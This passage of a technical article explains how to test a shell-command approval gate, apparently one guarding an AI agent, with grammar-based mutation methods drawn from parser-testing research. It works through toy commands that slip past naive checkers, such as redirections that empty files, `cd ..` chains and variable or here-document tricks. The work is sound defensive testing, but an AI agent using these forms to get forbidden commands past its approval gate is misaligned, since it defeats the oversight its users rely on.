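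That line never places `git status` before `&&`, so it would not expose a checker that mishandles the combination. The stricter *context-dependent rule coverage* requires using every rule in every position where it can occur. Adding `git status && ls notes` and `cat a.txt` achieves it here.

Van Heerden, Raselimo and colleagues (2020), in *Grammar-Based Testing for Little Languages*, measured how much coverage criteria help by testing 61 compilers that second-year students had written for a small teaching language. A set of 46 valid programs with rule coverage exposed 11 compilers that wrongly reported a syntax error. A set of 79 programs with context-dependent coverage exposed 12, and larger systematic sets of up to 4,571 programs exposed as many as 20. The instructor's 182 handwritten valid programs exposed 50. For a command gate, this suggests keeping the handwritten examples and adding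 generated ones.

### Why permitted commands cannot expose a false allow

A test generated from the grammar will detect a checker that needlessly sends `git status && ls notes` to the user for approval. But a checker that approves every command will pass all such tests, however many are run. A generator that follows the grammar produces only members of $P$, and a false allow is by definition outside $P$.

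In *Fully Automated Compiler Testing of a Reasoning Engine via Mutated Grammar Fuzzing*, Koroglu and Wotawa (2019) compared correct and randomly altered grammars for testing the input compiler of a program that draws logical conclusions from facts and rules. In one week, they ran 1,490,388 inputs from the correct grammar, which together used every grammar rule, and found no fault. In another week, they altered the grammar at random before generating each input. They ran only 1,026 inputs, and two revealed the same fault: after a closing parenthesis, the compiler accepted a second statement with no separator before it. The program then drew conclusions it should not have.

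The second run was much smaller because a randomly altered grammar can still produce valid inputs. Koroglu and Wotawa had to check each input with a separate recognizer, a program that decides whether a text belongs to the original language. The recognizer's running time grew with the cube of the input's length, and one very long input took nearly a day.

### Mutating a rule so that the result is always forbidden

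Raselimo, Taljaard and Fischer (2019), in *Breaking Parsers*, proposed two ways to generate inputs that are certain to be invalid. Word mutation changes the tokens of a finished command, while rule mutation changes the grammar before deriving any command. Both rely on finding two tokens that can never be adjacent in a valid command, so any command containing that pair is invalid.

*Breaking Student Parsers with Generated Test Cases* (Johansson, 2020), a course paper from Lund University, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow by hand. The first step is to list each token's *follow set*, the tokens that can come directly after it in some valid text. The list for the toy grammar is short, even with the end of the line counted as a token.

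| Token | What can follow it in a permitted line |
|---|---|
| `ls` | `PATH` |
| `cat` | `PATH` |
| `git` | `status` |
| `PATH` | `&&`, end of line |
| `status` | `&&`, end of line |
| `&&` | `ls`, `cat`, `git` |

The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. **Change one rule.** Delete, insert or replace a symbol on its right-hand side.
2. **Look at a join.** Choose a place between two symbols in the changed rule (or at one of its ends). Collect every token that could end up immediately to the left of it and every token that could end up immediately to the right.
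3. **Check the pairs.** Keep the changed rule if, in the original grammar, no token in the right-hand set can follow any token in the left-hand set. In symbols, the condition is $\text{follow}(\text{left}) \cap \text{right} = \varnothing$. One join that satisfies it is enough.
4. **Derive a command** that uses the changed rule.

Suppose the tester replaces `status` with `PATH`, so that the rule reads `Cmd → git PATH`. At the join, the left-hand set is `git` and the right-hand set is `PATH`. Only `status` can follow `git`, so the sets don't overlap and the tester keeps the rule. Every line derived with this rule, whether `git a.txt` alone or a longer line that includes it, has a path directly after `git`, which no permitted line has.

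Replacing `ls` with `cat` in `Cmd → ls PATH` gives `Cmd → cat PATH`, which is already in the grammar. The check fails at every join, because `cat` may start a line or follow `&&`, and a path may follow `cat` and may precede `&&` or end the line. The altered grammar produces only permitted commands, so the tester must discard it. Otherwise the suite would label `cat a.txt` as forbidden and report a correct approval as a false allow.

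Replacing `&&` with a semicolon gives `Line → Cmd ; Line`. A command can end only in `PATH` or `status`, and only `&&` or the end of the line can follow either token, so the tester keeps this rule too. The rule produces `ls notes; cat a.txt`, in which Bash runs the second command whether or not the first succeeds. The policy permits both commands separately but doesn't permit the semicolon, so this line tests whether the checker accepts an operator outside the policy.

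The same check sorts other changes:

| Changed rule | What the change did | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Line → Cmd Line` | deleted `&&` | keep | `ls notes git status` |
| `Cmd → ls` | deleted `PATH` | keep | `ls` |
| `Cmd → ls PATH PATH` | inserted a second path | keep | `ls notes src` |
| `Line → Cmd && Cmd` | replaced `Line` with `Cmd` | discard | `ls notes && git status` |

The example in the top row looks like two commands with the operator missing. Bash would run it as one command, `ls`, with `notes`, `git` and `status` as the three paths to list. The policy still forbids the line, because `ls` may take only one path.

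### Making sure that the guarantee survives

The guarantee applies only to derivations that use the changed rule. A changed grammar usually still has its other rules, so a random derivation may use only those and produce a valid command. Johansson reports that Raselimo and colleagues give no method for avoiding this, and supplies one. The tool takes the shortest text that the changed rule can produce, then works outwards to the start variable, filling every other variable with its own shortest text. For `Cmd → git PATH`, the shortest text is `git PATH`, which is also the complete line.

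Some changed grammars cannot produce any text. Inserting `Line` at the end of `Line → Cmd` passes the pair check, but afterwards both rules for `Line` end in another `Line`, so no derivation finishes. Johansson's tool skips these grammars.

A tool can also make an invalid program valid when it turns tokens into text. Johansson's generator once placed the keyword `while` directly after a variable called `a`, a pair that the teaching language forbids. It printed them without a space as `awhile`, a legal variable name, so the program was valid.

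The toy grammar has the same weakness. If the project contains a file called `status` and the generator uses it to fill in `git PATH`, the result is `git status`, which the policy permits. Choosing the folder `notes` gives `git notes`, which is outside the policy but is a real Git command that lists annotations. A tester can remove mislabeled commands like `git status` by parsing each finished command with the original grammar and discarding any that it accepts.

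Van Heerden and colleagues used rule mutation to generate 9,971 programs, each containing a syntax error, and tested their 61 student compilers on them. Of these compilers, 45 let at least one program through without reporting an error. The instructor's 48 handwritten invalid programs exposed the same kind of failure in 36 compilers. For valid programs, the handwritten tests had done better than the generated ones. The generated tests did better here, but there were about 200 times as many of them as handwritten tests.

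Johansson's own results were less encouraging. Word and rule mutation together produced 9,316 invalid programs for another teaching language, and Johansson ran 900 of them against 724 student parsers. Only about 35 exposed a faulty parser, and none exposed one that the teachers' 128 tests had missed. Six faulty parsers passed the generated suite but failed the teachers' tests.

One reason was that some invalid programs contain no impossible pair of neighbouring tokens. In the teachers' language, `x = x = 0` is invalid, but each pair in it can occur in a valid program. The toy grammar avoids this problem because any sequence made entirely of permitted pairs, from the start of the line to the end, is permitted. Even a limit of two commands per line would introduce the problem. It would forbid `ls notes && cat a.txt && git status`, although every pair in that line is permitted.

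### Gmutator and G+M

Bendrissou, Cadar and Donaldson (2024) gave up the guarantee in *Grammar Mutation for Testing Input Parsers* so that they could alter inputs more freely. They built two tools on Grammarinator, a program that generates random inputs from a grammar.

Their first tool, Gmutator, changes the grammar. It applies three random mutations to a copy of the original, has Grammarinator generate 40 inputs from the result, and then starts again with a new copy. It has four kinds of mutation, which would do the following to the toy policy:

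| Mutation | Toy version | A new line it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Let something repeat any number of times | `ls PATH` becomes `ls` with zero or more paths | `ls notes src` |
| Join two alternatives together | adds `ls PATH cat PATH` as a command | `ls notes cat a.txt` |
| Drop a ban on certain characters | a path may now contain any character | `ls a;b.txt` |
| Add an alternative to a symbol | `git status` becomes `git` with `status` or a path | `git a.txt` |

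These mutations only enlarge the language, so the altered grammar can still produce everything the original could. Bendrissou and colleagues wanted this because it allows a long input that is valid except for one disturbed part in the middle. The drawback is that some of the output is completely valid. In the bottom row, Grammarinator may choose `status` again, which produces an ordinary permitted command. Rule mutation avoids this by replacing the original rule and requiring the derivation to use the replacement.

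The other tool, G+M (short for "grammar plus mutations"), does not change the grammar. Grammarinator generates a valid input, and G+M then makes one to three random changes to the text without using any knowledge of the input's structure. It can duplicate a stretch of characters, delete a stretch, or insert a keyword from the grammar at a random position. Deleting the last two letters of `git status` gives `git stat`, which the toy policy forbids. Deleting the last letter of `ls notes` gives `ls note`, which is still permitted if the project has a file with that name.

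Neither tool guarantees that an input is invalid, so the researchers checked every input with a parser built from the original grammar. They counted an *accept-invalid* case when that parser rejected an input but the program under test accepted it. They tested twelve programs, three each for JSON and XML (formats for structured data), the programming language Lua, and web addresses. They ran each tool on each program three times, for 24 hours each time. The table gives the average number of accept-invalid cases per run for five of the twelve programs.

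| Program | Format | Grammarinator alone | Gmutator | G+M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | JSON | 0 | 1,645 | 1,927 |
| Simdjson | JSON | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Luac | Lua | 0 | 309 | 38 |
| Wget | web addresses | 0 | 24,457 | 57,894 |
| Libxml2 | XML | 0 | 138 | 25 |

Grammarinator on its own found no cases in any of the twelve programs because it generates only valid inputs. G+M found more cases than Gmutator in eight programs and fewer in three, and neither tool found any in Simdjson. The researchers attribute this partly to settings, since G+M changes every input while many Gmutator inputs never use a changed rule. When they raised the number of grammar mutations from three to nine in a one-hour trial, Gmutator found more cases than G+M in five programs.

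The large counts are misleading because most of the cases were duplicates. The researchers sorted them by hand and found that each program generally had no more than six distinct problems, and that both tools found the same ones. So even if a checker fails 20,000 negative tests, the failures may all come from one bug.

The team sent 17 reports to developers, who fixed 9, confirmed 4, rejected 2 and had not yet answered the other 2. Three of the fixes were to the reference grammars. One grammar didn't allow an XML tag name to start with an underscore, although the XML standard does. The team had also discarded six apparent faults because the program's documentation explained the difference.

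The most serious fault reported was in Wget, a program that downloads files. When the user name in a web address contained a semicolon, Wget treated part of the login details as the name of the server to contact. Two other programs handled the same address correctly. The fault, which received a critical CVE, resembles the parser differentials behind many command-gate failures because Wget split the text in the wrong place.

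*Repair-Driven Greybox Fuzzing* (Bendrissou, Donaldson and Cadar, 2026), a later paper by the same team, takes the opposite approach. It damages an input at random, then uses a grammar to repair it so that the input gets past the parser and exercises the code behind it. This is useful for testing a language interpreter, but for a command gate the repair would undo the negative test by making the input valid again.

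### Changing the conditions as well as the rules

Some requirements don't fit into a context-free rule. In the toy policy, a path must lie inside the project folder. `cat ../diary.txt` breaks that requirement, but a generator that treats every path as the same token can't distinguish it from `cat a.txt`. Testers call such requirements *semantic constraints*, and a generator can mutate them too.

Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, tried this on a different kind of parser. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a standard for digital signatures. To verify a signature, a program recovers a block of bytes and checks its layout: two fixed bytes, padding, a separator, and a structure containing a hash of the signed message. If the program doesn't check the layout strictly, an attacker may be able to forge a signature without the private key.

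Their grammar had 20 rules for the layout and 8 semantic constraints, such as a minimum length for the padding. They defined 13 mutation operators:

- Nine change the layout without regard for whether the stated lengths still match the contents. They remove a field, copy one field's value into another, repeat a value, swap two values, swap the order of two fields, alter a type marker, use a longer notation for a length, move bytes from one field to another, or add a stray byte at the end.
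- One lengthens or shortens a field and updates its stated length to match, which creates a mismatch with the surrounding structure.
- Three change the constraints. They delete a constraint, reverse its comparison (so that "at least 8 bytes" becomes "fewer than 8 bytes"), or exchange parts of two constraints.

OpenAI's language model GPT-5-nano wrote a script for each of 1,500 mutated grammars, and each script generated 20 test inputs. Kozyreva and Hoque ran the 30,000 inputs on 48 implementations and compared the verdicts with those of Morpheus, an earlier testing tool with a formally verified oracle. The inputs reproduced 10 of the 13 classes of violation that Morpheus had identified, including all 5 that could allow forgery. They also revealed a new fault, in which one library accepted a block without its required first byte.

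None of these results came from the three constraint operators, although each appeared in about 200 of the mutated grammars. Kozyreva and Hoque blame the language model. Of its scripts, 99.8% ran, but only 17.5% faithfully implemented the grammar they were supposed to follow. One of the three violations that the study missed was accepting fewer than 8 bytes of padding, which reversing the padding constraint should have tested. The scripts either did not apply the reversed constraint or could not satisfy both it and the required total length.

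That explanation fits the padding example but doesn't fully account for the zero. When a grammar had only constraint mutations, the script was faithful 30.3% of the time. With only the nine mismatching layout mutations, the figure was 13.3%, yet those mutations exposed many faults. Only 99 grammars had constraint mutations alone, which gave about 30 faithful scripts, and the grammar being mutated had only 8 constraints to change. The experiment may have been too small to show what constraint mutations can do.

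Other researchers have had better results breaking constraints without asking a language model to write the generator. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) describes a method that starts with a valid network message and uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting given conditions, to break exactly one requirement, leaving every other field unchanged. In one example, the parser correctly rejected a message with a forbidden length but accepted one with a forbidden router identifier of 0. Van Heerden and colleagues added markers to their grammar at each point where a program declares or uses a name. By changing what a marker does, they could produce a program whose only error was one undeclared name. A test suite with 15 such error types detected more failures and crashes than the instructor's suite, and also found errors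 in the instructor's compiler.

For the toy policy, the equivalent is a generator that deliberately fills `PATH` with a location outside the project and labels the resulting command as forbidden. It needs only a list of suitable paths and a rule for deciding where each one leads, without a solver or language model.

### What an accepted command proves

If the grammar states the policy correctly, a checker that approves a line that is certainly outside the grammar accepts more than the policy permits. This is not always dangerous. Of the 13 classes of violation that Morpheus found, 5 could let an attacker forge a signature, 1 was a buffer overflow (the program reads past the end of its input), and the other 7 were minor leniencies.

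Developers sometimes accept invalid inputs on purpose. Bendrissou and colleagues reported that Parson, a JSON library, accepted lists with a trailing comma. Its developers agreed that this was invalid JSON but declined to change the parser, citing the principle that programs should be tolerant in what they accept. Tolerance is much harder to justify in a command gate, where accepting an input may mean running it without asking for approval.

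Among the toy examples, approving `ls notes src` would be harmless and may well mean that the grammar is too narrow. If the team is happy for `ls` to take several paths, it should change the grammar and keep the checker. Approving `git a.txt` is a real error, but the line is inert in the previous section's terms, because Git will normally just report that it has no such command.

Approving `ls notes; cat a.txt` is also harmless, but the approval doesn't show whether the checker examined both commands or read only the first word, like the toy checker from earlier. The tester can find out by replacing the second command with a forbidden one, as in `ls notes; touch marker.txt`. Only a checker that examines both commands will reject this version.

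## How are valid commands mutated into invalid ones?

Word mutation edits the tokens of a permitted command. Raselimo and colleagues use four edits: deleting a token, inserting one, replacing one, and swapping two neighbours. They keep an edited command only if it contains an *impossible pair*, meaning two adjacent tokens that are never adjacent in any valid command.

### Finding the impossible pairs

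A tester should add a few tokens that the policy never uses to the toy grammar's six, because a checker may mishandle them. This example adds the separator `;` and the redirection `>`. It also puts a start marker and an end marker around each line, so that a wrong first or last token forms a pair with a marker.

The left half of a pair can be the start marker or any of the eight tokens, and the right half can be any of the eight tokens or the end marker. That gives 9 × 9 = 81 ordered pairs. Three are possible because a permitted line can start with `ls`, `cat` or `git`, and the follow sets in the previous section add ten more. The remaining 68 pairs are impossible, including all 32 that contain `;` or `>`.

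With the pairs in hand, the algorithm is short:

1. Take a permitted command and make one edit.
2. Look up each pair of neighbours that the edit created.
3. If at least one is impossible, keep the result as a negative test. Otherwise, discard it.

Every kept command is forbidden because it contains an impossible pair, which by definition appears in no line that the grammar can produce.

Only the new pairs need checking, since all the others come from a valid command. Johansson gives a condition for each edit, and the table restates the conditions using letters for tokens.

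| Edit | Before | After | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete b | a b c | a c | a c |
| insert b | a c | a b c | a b, b c |
| replace b with d | a b c | a d c | a d, d c |
| swap b and c | a b c d | a c b d | a c, c b, b d |

Johansson's printed condition for swaps gives c d as the middle pair. This looks like a mistake, because c and d are no longer neighbours after the swap, and anyone implementing the method should correct it.

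### Ninety-two edits to one command

Take `git status && cat PATH` as the starting command. For a command of $n$ tokens and a list of $k$ test tokens, the number of single edits is

$$\underbrace{n}_{\text{deletions}} + \underbrace{n(k-1)}_{\text{replacements}} + \underbrace{(n+1)k}_{\text{insertions}} + \underbrace{(n-1)}_{\text{swaps}} = 2nk + n + k - 1.$$

With $n = 5$ and $k = 8$, there are 5 deletions, 35 replacements, 48 insertions and 4 swaps, or 92 edits in all.

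Five of the 92 mutated lines are duplicates, which leaves 87 distinct lines. Inserting a second `git` before the first gives the same line as inserting it after, and the same is true of the other four tokens. Replacing `cat` with `ls` gives `git status && ls PATH`, which is still permitted. The algorithm discards this line because both new pairs (`&& ls` and `ls PATH`) are possible. The other 86 lines each contain an impossible pair.

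Under other policies, the tester has to discard more edits because the edited lines are still permitted. For example, if the toy policy also allowed `ls` without a path, deleting `PATH` from `ls PATH && git status` would leave a permitted line.

A 2014 paper by Lutovac and Dragan Bojić on testing the parser for an industrial robot language describes an older version of the method. It inserts or substitutes a token that cannot follow the token on its left, without checking the token on its right. One impossible pair is enough to guarantee that the result is invalid, so the tests are sound. But starting from the same toy command, `git status && cat PATH`, this version would never insert `ls` to make `git status && ls cat PATH`, because `ls` may follow `&&` and the impossible pair, `ls cat`, is to the right.

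### A checker that reads only the first word

Suppose a checker approves any line whose first word is `ls`, `cat` or `git`. To see what its mistakes would lead to, let `a.txt` stand in for `PATH`, in a Git project that has a file of that name but none called `ls`, `cat`, `git` or `status`. The commands get no keyboard input, so `cat` without a file name stops at once.

The checker approves the one permitted line, which is correct. It stops 12 of the 86 forbidden lines, all of them lines in which the edit put something else at the front. It approves the other 74, and Bash would treat them in four different ways:

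| What Bash would do | Lines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| report a syntax error and run nothing | 13 | `git status && && cat a.txt` |
| run the line, with at least one command failing | 40 | `git status && a.txt` |
| run the line without errors, only reading | 16 | `git status; cat a.txt` |
| create, empty or overwrite a file | 5 | `git status > cat a.txt` |

All 74 are false allows, because the policy forbids them. Only the last five are active inputs, because only they produce a forbidden effect. In the example shown, Bash writes Git's output to a new file called `cat`. A worse case is `git status && > a.txt`, which empties `a.txt` because Bash opens the file for writing even when no command precedes the redirection.

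Each of those five lines contains `>`. A tester who had used only the policy's own six tokens would have had 64 guaranteed negatives, none of which would have changed a file. So the choice of extra tokens matters much more than the number of tests.

It would be wrong to report the 74 forbidden lines that the original checker approves as 74 bugs, because many of them share a cause. A slightly better checker helps separate the causes. It splits each line at every `&&`, checks the first word of each part, and refuses any line with an empty part. It approves 55 of the forbidden lines, 19 fewer than the original checker. Those 19 lines are evidence that the original checker ignores whatever comes after `&&`. The other 55, including three of the five lines that write to a file, still get through because the better checker ignores arguments and the other operators.

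Of the 19 lines that show the checker ignoring the second command, 17 do nothing forbidden when Bash runs them. The line `git status && a.txt` fails because no program is called `a.txt`, but the checker approved it, which shows that it never checked the name after `&&`. Discarding every line that fails in the shell would have removed most of the evidence for this bug.

### Sixty-one student compilers

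Van Heerden and colleagues also tried word mutation on compilers written by students in a compulsory computer architecture course at Stellenbosch University. Over a semester, each of the 94 students wrote a compiler in C that translated a small language called AMPL into Java bytecode, working from a 60-page specification that included the grammar. For most, it was their first use of C at university. The researchers removed 33 submissions that did not build or run, leaving 61 that averaged about 1,300 lines of code.

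The researchers applied word mutation to the 46 valid programs with rule coverage, once using impossible pairs and once using an extension that also looks for impossible triples. In an impossible triple, each pair is possible but the three tokens never occur in a row. They compared the results with the instructor's 48 invalid programs, which were built up over several years and hidden from the students before submission.

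| Source of the invalid programs | Programs | Compilers that reported no error on at least one | Compilers that crashed on at least one | Compilers that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word mutation, pairs | 41,874 | 44 | 42 | 15 |
| word mutation, triples | 43,350 | 44 | 42 | 15 |
| rule mutation | 9,971 | 45 | 42 | 16 |
| instructor | 48 | 36 | 34 | 24 |

Word mutation produced about 910 invalid programs from each valid one. It used four times as many tests as rule mutation but caught one fewer compiler accepting bad input. Looking for triples added 1,476 programs and changed none of the three results. But the table counts compilers with at least one failure, so it can't show whether the extra programs found more bugs in compilers that had already failed.

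Van Heerden and colleagues explain that the instructor aimed each test at a particular part of the compiler, but that the tests as a whole varied less than the mutated programs. Neither kind of test found everything. When the team combined the rule-mutation programs with 896 generated valid ones, all 61 compilers failed at least one test.

The researchers acknowledge that student code is probably easier to break than a commercial command gate. All the students also built on the same skeleton code, which could have skewed the results in either direction.

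An earlier Stellenbosch thesis, *Test case generation for context free grammars* (2018), used generated tests to assess parsers from two university courses and compared the results with those from handmade tests. One generator's results agreed well with the handmade results for valid inputs, but for invalid inputs there was no correlation between generated and handmade results. If the same holds for command gates, a checker that stops more mutants than another may be no better at stopping attacks that people write.

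### Cost, redundancy and the need for a grammar

By the formula above, the number of word mutations grows roughly with the length of the command times the number of test tokens, and each starting command needs its own set. The number of rule mutations depends on the size of the grammar. With the same eight tokens, the toy grammar's five rules allow 203 deletions, replacements and insertions, more than twice the 92 edits to `git status && cat PATH`. But the three toy lines that together use every rule in every position allow 276 word mutations in total, and adding a fourth line would increase that number without adding any rule mutations.

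In the student study, a compiler took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per test on average. Running all the word-mutation pairs on all 61 compilers one after another would therefore take roughly 70 to 140 hours, compared with 17 to 34 hours for the rule mutations. Johansson's run took almost three days, even with the suite cut to a tenth of its size to save time.

Much of that work is repetition, though the low yield of Johansson's invalid programs probably overstates the waste. One test appeared in both the generated and the teachers' suites, but a different number of parsers failed it in each. Johansson suspects that each parser was counted only for the first test it failed, so some programs that seemed useless might have seemed useful if they had run first.

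Redundant tests are easier to cut when word mutation is used on a command gate, because the tester knows which impossible pair each line contains. In the toy example, 68 pairs are impossible, so a first pass could use one line for each. This would not be a full suite, because a checker may handle a pair correctly near the start of a line but wrongly after an `&&`.

Rule mutation can make larger changes than word mutation. One of Johansson's rule mutants has a function declaration among the arguments of a function call, which no single-token edit could produce. Word mutation keeps the starting command almost intact, so the error is easy to find when a test fails.

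Rule mutation requires a grammar, but word mutation can, in principle, work from a set of valid commands and a table of pairs. The table has to come from the grammar, or from someone who knows the policy well enough to write it by hand. If a tester instead builds it from a log of approved commands and treats any pair that never appears as impossible, the mutated commands are no longer guaranteed to be invalid. For example, if nobody has yet run `ls notes && git status`, the pair `&& git` may be missing from the log although the policy permits it, and the suite would then report correct approvals as failures.

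### When pairs are too short

Checking for impossible triples catches some errors that checking pairs misses. For example, it catches Johansson's `x = x = 0`, because `= x =` never appears in a valid program. Johansson suggested checking longer sequences, and the student-compiler study did so with triples.

Long-range limits need much longer token sequences. If the toy policy allowed at most two commands per line, the shortest sequence that proves a violation would run from one `&&` to the next, as in `&& cat PATH &&`, which has four tokens. With a limit of ten commands, it would have 28.

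Another approach uses the parser's internal states. Parser generators commonly turn a grammar into an *LR automaton*, a network of states that the parser moves through as it reads tokens. A valid command corresponds to a path through this network. *Test Case Generation from Context Free Grammars using Generalized Traversal* describes an algorithm that generates valid tests by following these paths and invalid tests by altering a step in them. The Stellenbosch thesis *Coverage directed algorithms for test suite construction from LR-automata* develops the idea further because the automaton records context that the grammar's separate rules do not. The thesis reports good results compared with other generators that produce suites of about the same size. It also warns that what it calls bias can distort comparisons between algorithms, by making the same kind of algorithm cover noticeably different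 amounts of a program.

### Random edits without a guarantee

General-purpose fuzzers change characters rather than tokens and don't check whether the result is valid. The tester then needs a separate oracle to label each one. The line `git status && cat a.txt` has 23 characters, counting spaces, so there are 23 ways to delete one:

- 16 give a forbidden line, such as `gi status && cat a.txt`.
- 2 remove a space next to `&&`, which leaves the tokens unchanged, so the line is still permitted.
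- 5 shorten the file name, and the verdict depends on whether a file with the new name exists.

A suite that labelled all 23 commands as forbidden would count at least two correct approvals as checker errors. Bendrissou and colleagues used a parser for the original grammar as the oracle, and Li ran the mutated commands in a real shell. If a mutated command is guaranteed to be invalid, the tester needs only the checker's verdict and doesn't have to run the command.

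Using code coverage to guide the mutations doesn't show whether the program's answer is right either. Van Heerden and colleagues ran AFL, a fuzzer that changes inputs at random and keeps those that reach new code, on the instructor's compiler. Its inputs executed 73.6% of the compiler's lines, after which coverage stopped improving. They note that AFL gave them no better way to recognise a wrong answer than their own syntax tests did.

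Random character edits produce some commands that word mutation misses. Deleting the `c` from `cat` gives `at`, which is a job-scheduling program on many Linux machines. Deleting one `&` from `git status && cat a.txt` gives `git status & cat a.txt`, which makes Bash start the first command in the background and go straight on to the second. Word mutation would test that operator only if `&` were on the token list.

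## Why does changing tokens miss many dangerous commands?

A checker can stop every command that word mutation produces and still approve commands that write files or start programs. A dangerous command may contain no impossible pair of adjacent tokens. The policy may forbid it only because of something much earlier in the text. Its effects may depend on the state of the machine. The grammar itself may also permit the command, and then every test built from that grammar will count an approval as correct.

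### Forbidden lines without an impossible pair

Suppose the team adds one rule to the toy policy, which lets the agent put parentheses around a line:

```
Cmd → ( Line )
```

Bash runs the commands inside parentheses in a subshell, which is a copy of itself. The policy now permits `( ls PATH )` but not `( ls PATH`, which has no closing parenthesis. Yet every pair in the broken line also occurs in some permitted line. A line may start with `(`, `ls` may follow `(`, `PATH` may follow `ls`, and a line may end after `PATH`. Word mutation produces the broken line by deleting the last token of `( ls PATH )` but discards it because the pairs don't prove that it is invalid.

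With the policy's original six tokens and the two parentheses as test tokens, 71 different lines are one edit away from `( ls PATH )`. The policy permits only one of them, `( cat PATH )`. The pair test keeps 66 of the 70 forbidden lines and loses these four:

- `( ls PATH`
- `ls PATH )`
- `( ( ls PATH )`
- `( ls PATH ) )`

Checking longer runs of tokens doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tester checks every run of $k$ tokens in a line that opens a parenthesis, chains $k$ permitted commands with `&&` and never closes the parenthesis. The run that includes the parenthesis ends before the line does, so it also occurs in the correctly closed version. Every other run occurs in the same chain without parentheses. Every run therefore occurs in some valid line, but the whole line is invalid, however large $k$ is.

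A full parser for the grammar avoids this problem because it tracks how many parentheses are open. A tester who keeps every edited line that the parser rejects will keep all 70 forbidden lines. Bendrissou and colleagues labelled their inputs this way, and it adds little work for short commands.

Rule mutation can also help, but it needs a different check from the pair check described earlier. Deleting the closing parenthesis from the new rule leaves `Cmd → ( Line`, which the pair check discards for the same reason it discards `( ls PATH`. A tester can instead prove the changed rule bad by counting parentheses. Every other rule adds equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so any line derived with the changed rule has more opening ones than closing ones.

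None of the four lost lines is dangerous, since Bash reports a syntax error and runs nothing. However, the pair test can also lose active inputs. Suppose another rule lets the agent save a folder listing to one fixed file:

```
Cmd → ls PATH > list.txt
```

Replacing `ls` with `cat` gives `cat a.txt > list.txt`, which copies the contents of `a.txt` into `list.txt`. No rule permits this command, but `>` may now follow a path, so every pair of adjacent tokens is possible and the algorithm discards the line. If the algorithm had checked triples, it would have kept this line, because `cat PATH >` is impossible.

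### Words that must match and folders that change

Fischer's *Generating Well-Formed Programs for Fuzzing and Testing* considers how grammar-based tests should handle contextual constraints, which are requirements that link separate parts of the text. The shell has many of these. One applies to the *here-document*, a block of text inside a command that Bash passes to a program as input. The word after `<<` is the delimiter, and the block ends at the first line that consists of that word alone.

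Suppose the toy policy lets the agent print a message this way, and the agent proposes the following:

```
cat << END
hello
END
touch marker.txt
STOP
```

Bash prints `hello`, creates `marker.txt` and then fails to find a program called `STOP`. If the first line had `STOP` instead of `END`, the `touch` line would be part of the message, and Bash would print it without running it. A grammar with a single token type for ordinary words turns both versions into the same sequence of tokens, so no edit to that sequence can change one version into the other. A checker that doesn't compare the two delimiter words must classify both versions the same way.

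No context-free grammar can require an arbitrary word to appear again later, although a tester could write a separate rule for each of a few fixed delimiters. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) describes a more awkward case, where one line starts two here-documents. The text for the first command begins on the next line, and the text for the second follows it. The paper's parser has to read past both delimiters and fill in the texts afterwards.

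*Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) describes a parser that turns scripts in a subset of the POSIX shell language into syntax trees without running them. It explains that even dividing a script into tokens requires knowing what the parser can accept at each point. For example, `LC_ALL=C ls notes` begins with an environment setting, but in `ls LC_ALL=C` the same characters are the name of a file to list. Similarly, `do` is a keyword inside a loop but a file name in `ls do`. A tester who edits a list of tokens has already assumed one reading of the text, and the checker and the shell may disagree about that reading.

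An earlier command can also change what a later one does. The command `cd` changes the current folder, which is where relative paths start. Suppose the team now permits semicolons, `cd` into folders inside the project, and `cat` for any file inside the project. The project folder contains a file called `diary.txt`, and so does the folder above it.

| Command | Folder in which `cat` runs | File that `cat` prints |
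|---|---|---|
| `cat ../diary.txt` | project | the one outside the project |
| `cd notes && cat ../diary.txt` | `notes` | the one inside the project |
| `( cd notes ) && cat ../diary.txt` | project | the one outside the project |
| `cd notes; cat ../diary.txt`, if `notes` exists | `notes` | the one inside the project |
| `cd notes; cat ../diary.txt`, if `notes` does not exist | project | the one outside the project |

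All five rows contain `cat ../diary.txt`, which is permitted in two and forbidden in three. The parentheses matter because they start a subshell with its own current folder, so a `cd` inside them has no effect after the subshell ends. The semicolon matters because Bash runs the next command even if `cd` fails, whereas with `&&` it runs the next command only if `cd` succeeds.

A dangerous command can also contain a path that looks safe. If the team had permitted `cd` into any folder because `cd` changes no files, the agent could run `cd .. && cat diary.txt`, which reads a file in the parent folder even though the path given to `cat` contains no `..`. Some agents might keep one shell open between commands, so the `cd` could be in an earlier command that the gate has already approved. Jing's experimental gate splits a line at semicolons and checks each command separately, and he lists carrying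 state from one command to the next among the things it cannot do.

### The same text in a different state

The last two rows of the table have identical text and differ only in the contents of the disk, so changing tokens could never turn one into the other.

Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, made this dependence on state explicit. They wrote Smoosh, a mathematical model of the shell that also runs as a working shell. On three test suites, it followed the POSIX standard more closely than seven other shells, including Bash. Leaving out one detail about error handling, the model describes each step of a command as

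$$(\sigma, c) \rightarrow (\sigma', c')$$

Running the command $c$ for one step in state $\sigma$ produces a new state $\sigma'$ and leaves $c'$, whatever remains of the command. The state includes variables, functions, aliases, the current folder and settings. Files on disk are instead part of the surrounding operating system, which Smoosh can either use or simulate. A checker that examines only the command's text has no access to $\sigma$.

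Most of the trouble comes from expansion, which takes place in four stages:

1. The shell replaces `~` with the user's home folder, variables with their values, `$( )` with a command's output, and arithmetic with its result.
2. It splits the results into separate words, normally at spaces.
3. It replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

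If the variable `x` contains `a b`, then `ls $x` lists two files called `a` and `b`. Quotation marks, as in `ls "$x"`, prevent the split in the second stage, so the shell looks for one file called `a b`. Greenberg and Blatt left `*` out of their description of the shell's syntax because matching it requires searching the disk, which is not part of parsing.

Suppose the toy policy accepts variables and patterns wherever it accepts a path:

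| Command | State | What Bash does |
|---|---|---|
| `cat $F` | `F` contains `a.txt` | prints one project file |
| `cat $F` | `F` contains `a.txt b.txt` | prints two project files |
| `cat $F` | `F` contains `../diary.txt` | prints a file outside the project |
| `cat *.txt` | `b.txt` is a link to the outside diary | prints the diary among the other files |
| `ls notes` | the shell has a function called `ls` | runs the function instead of the program |

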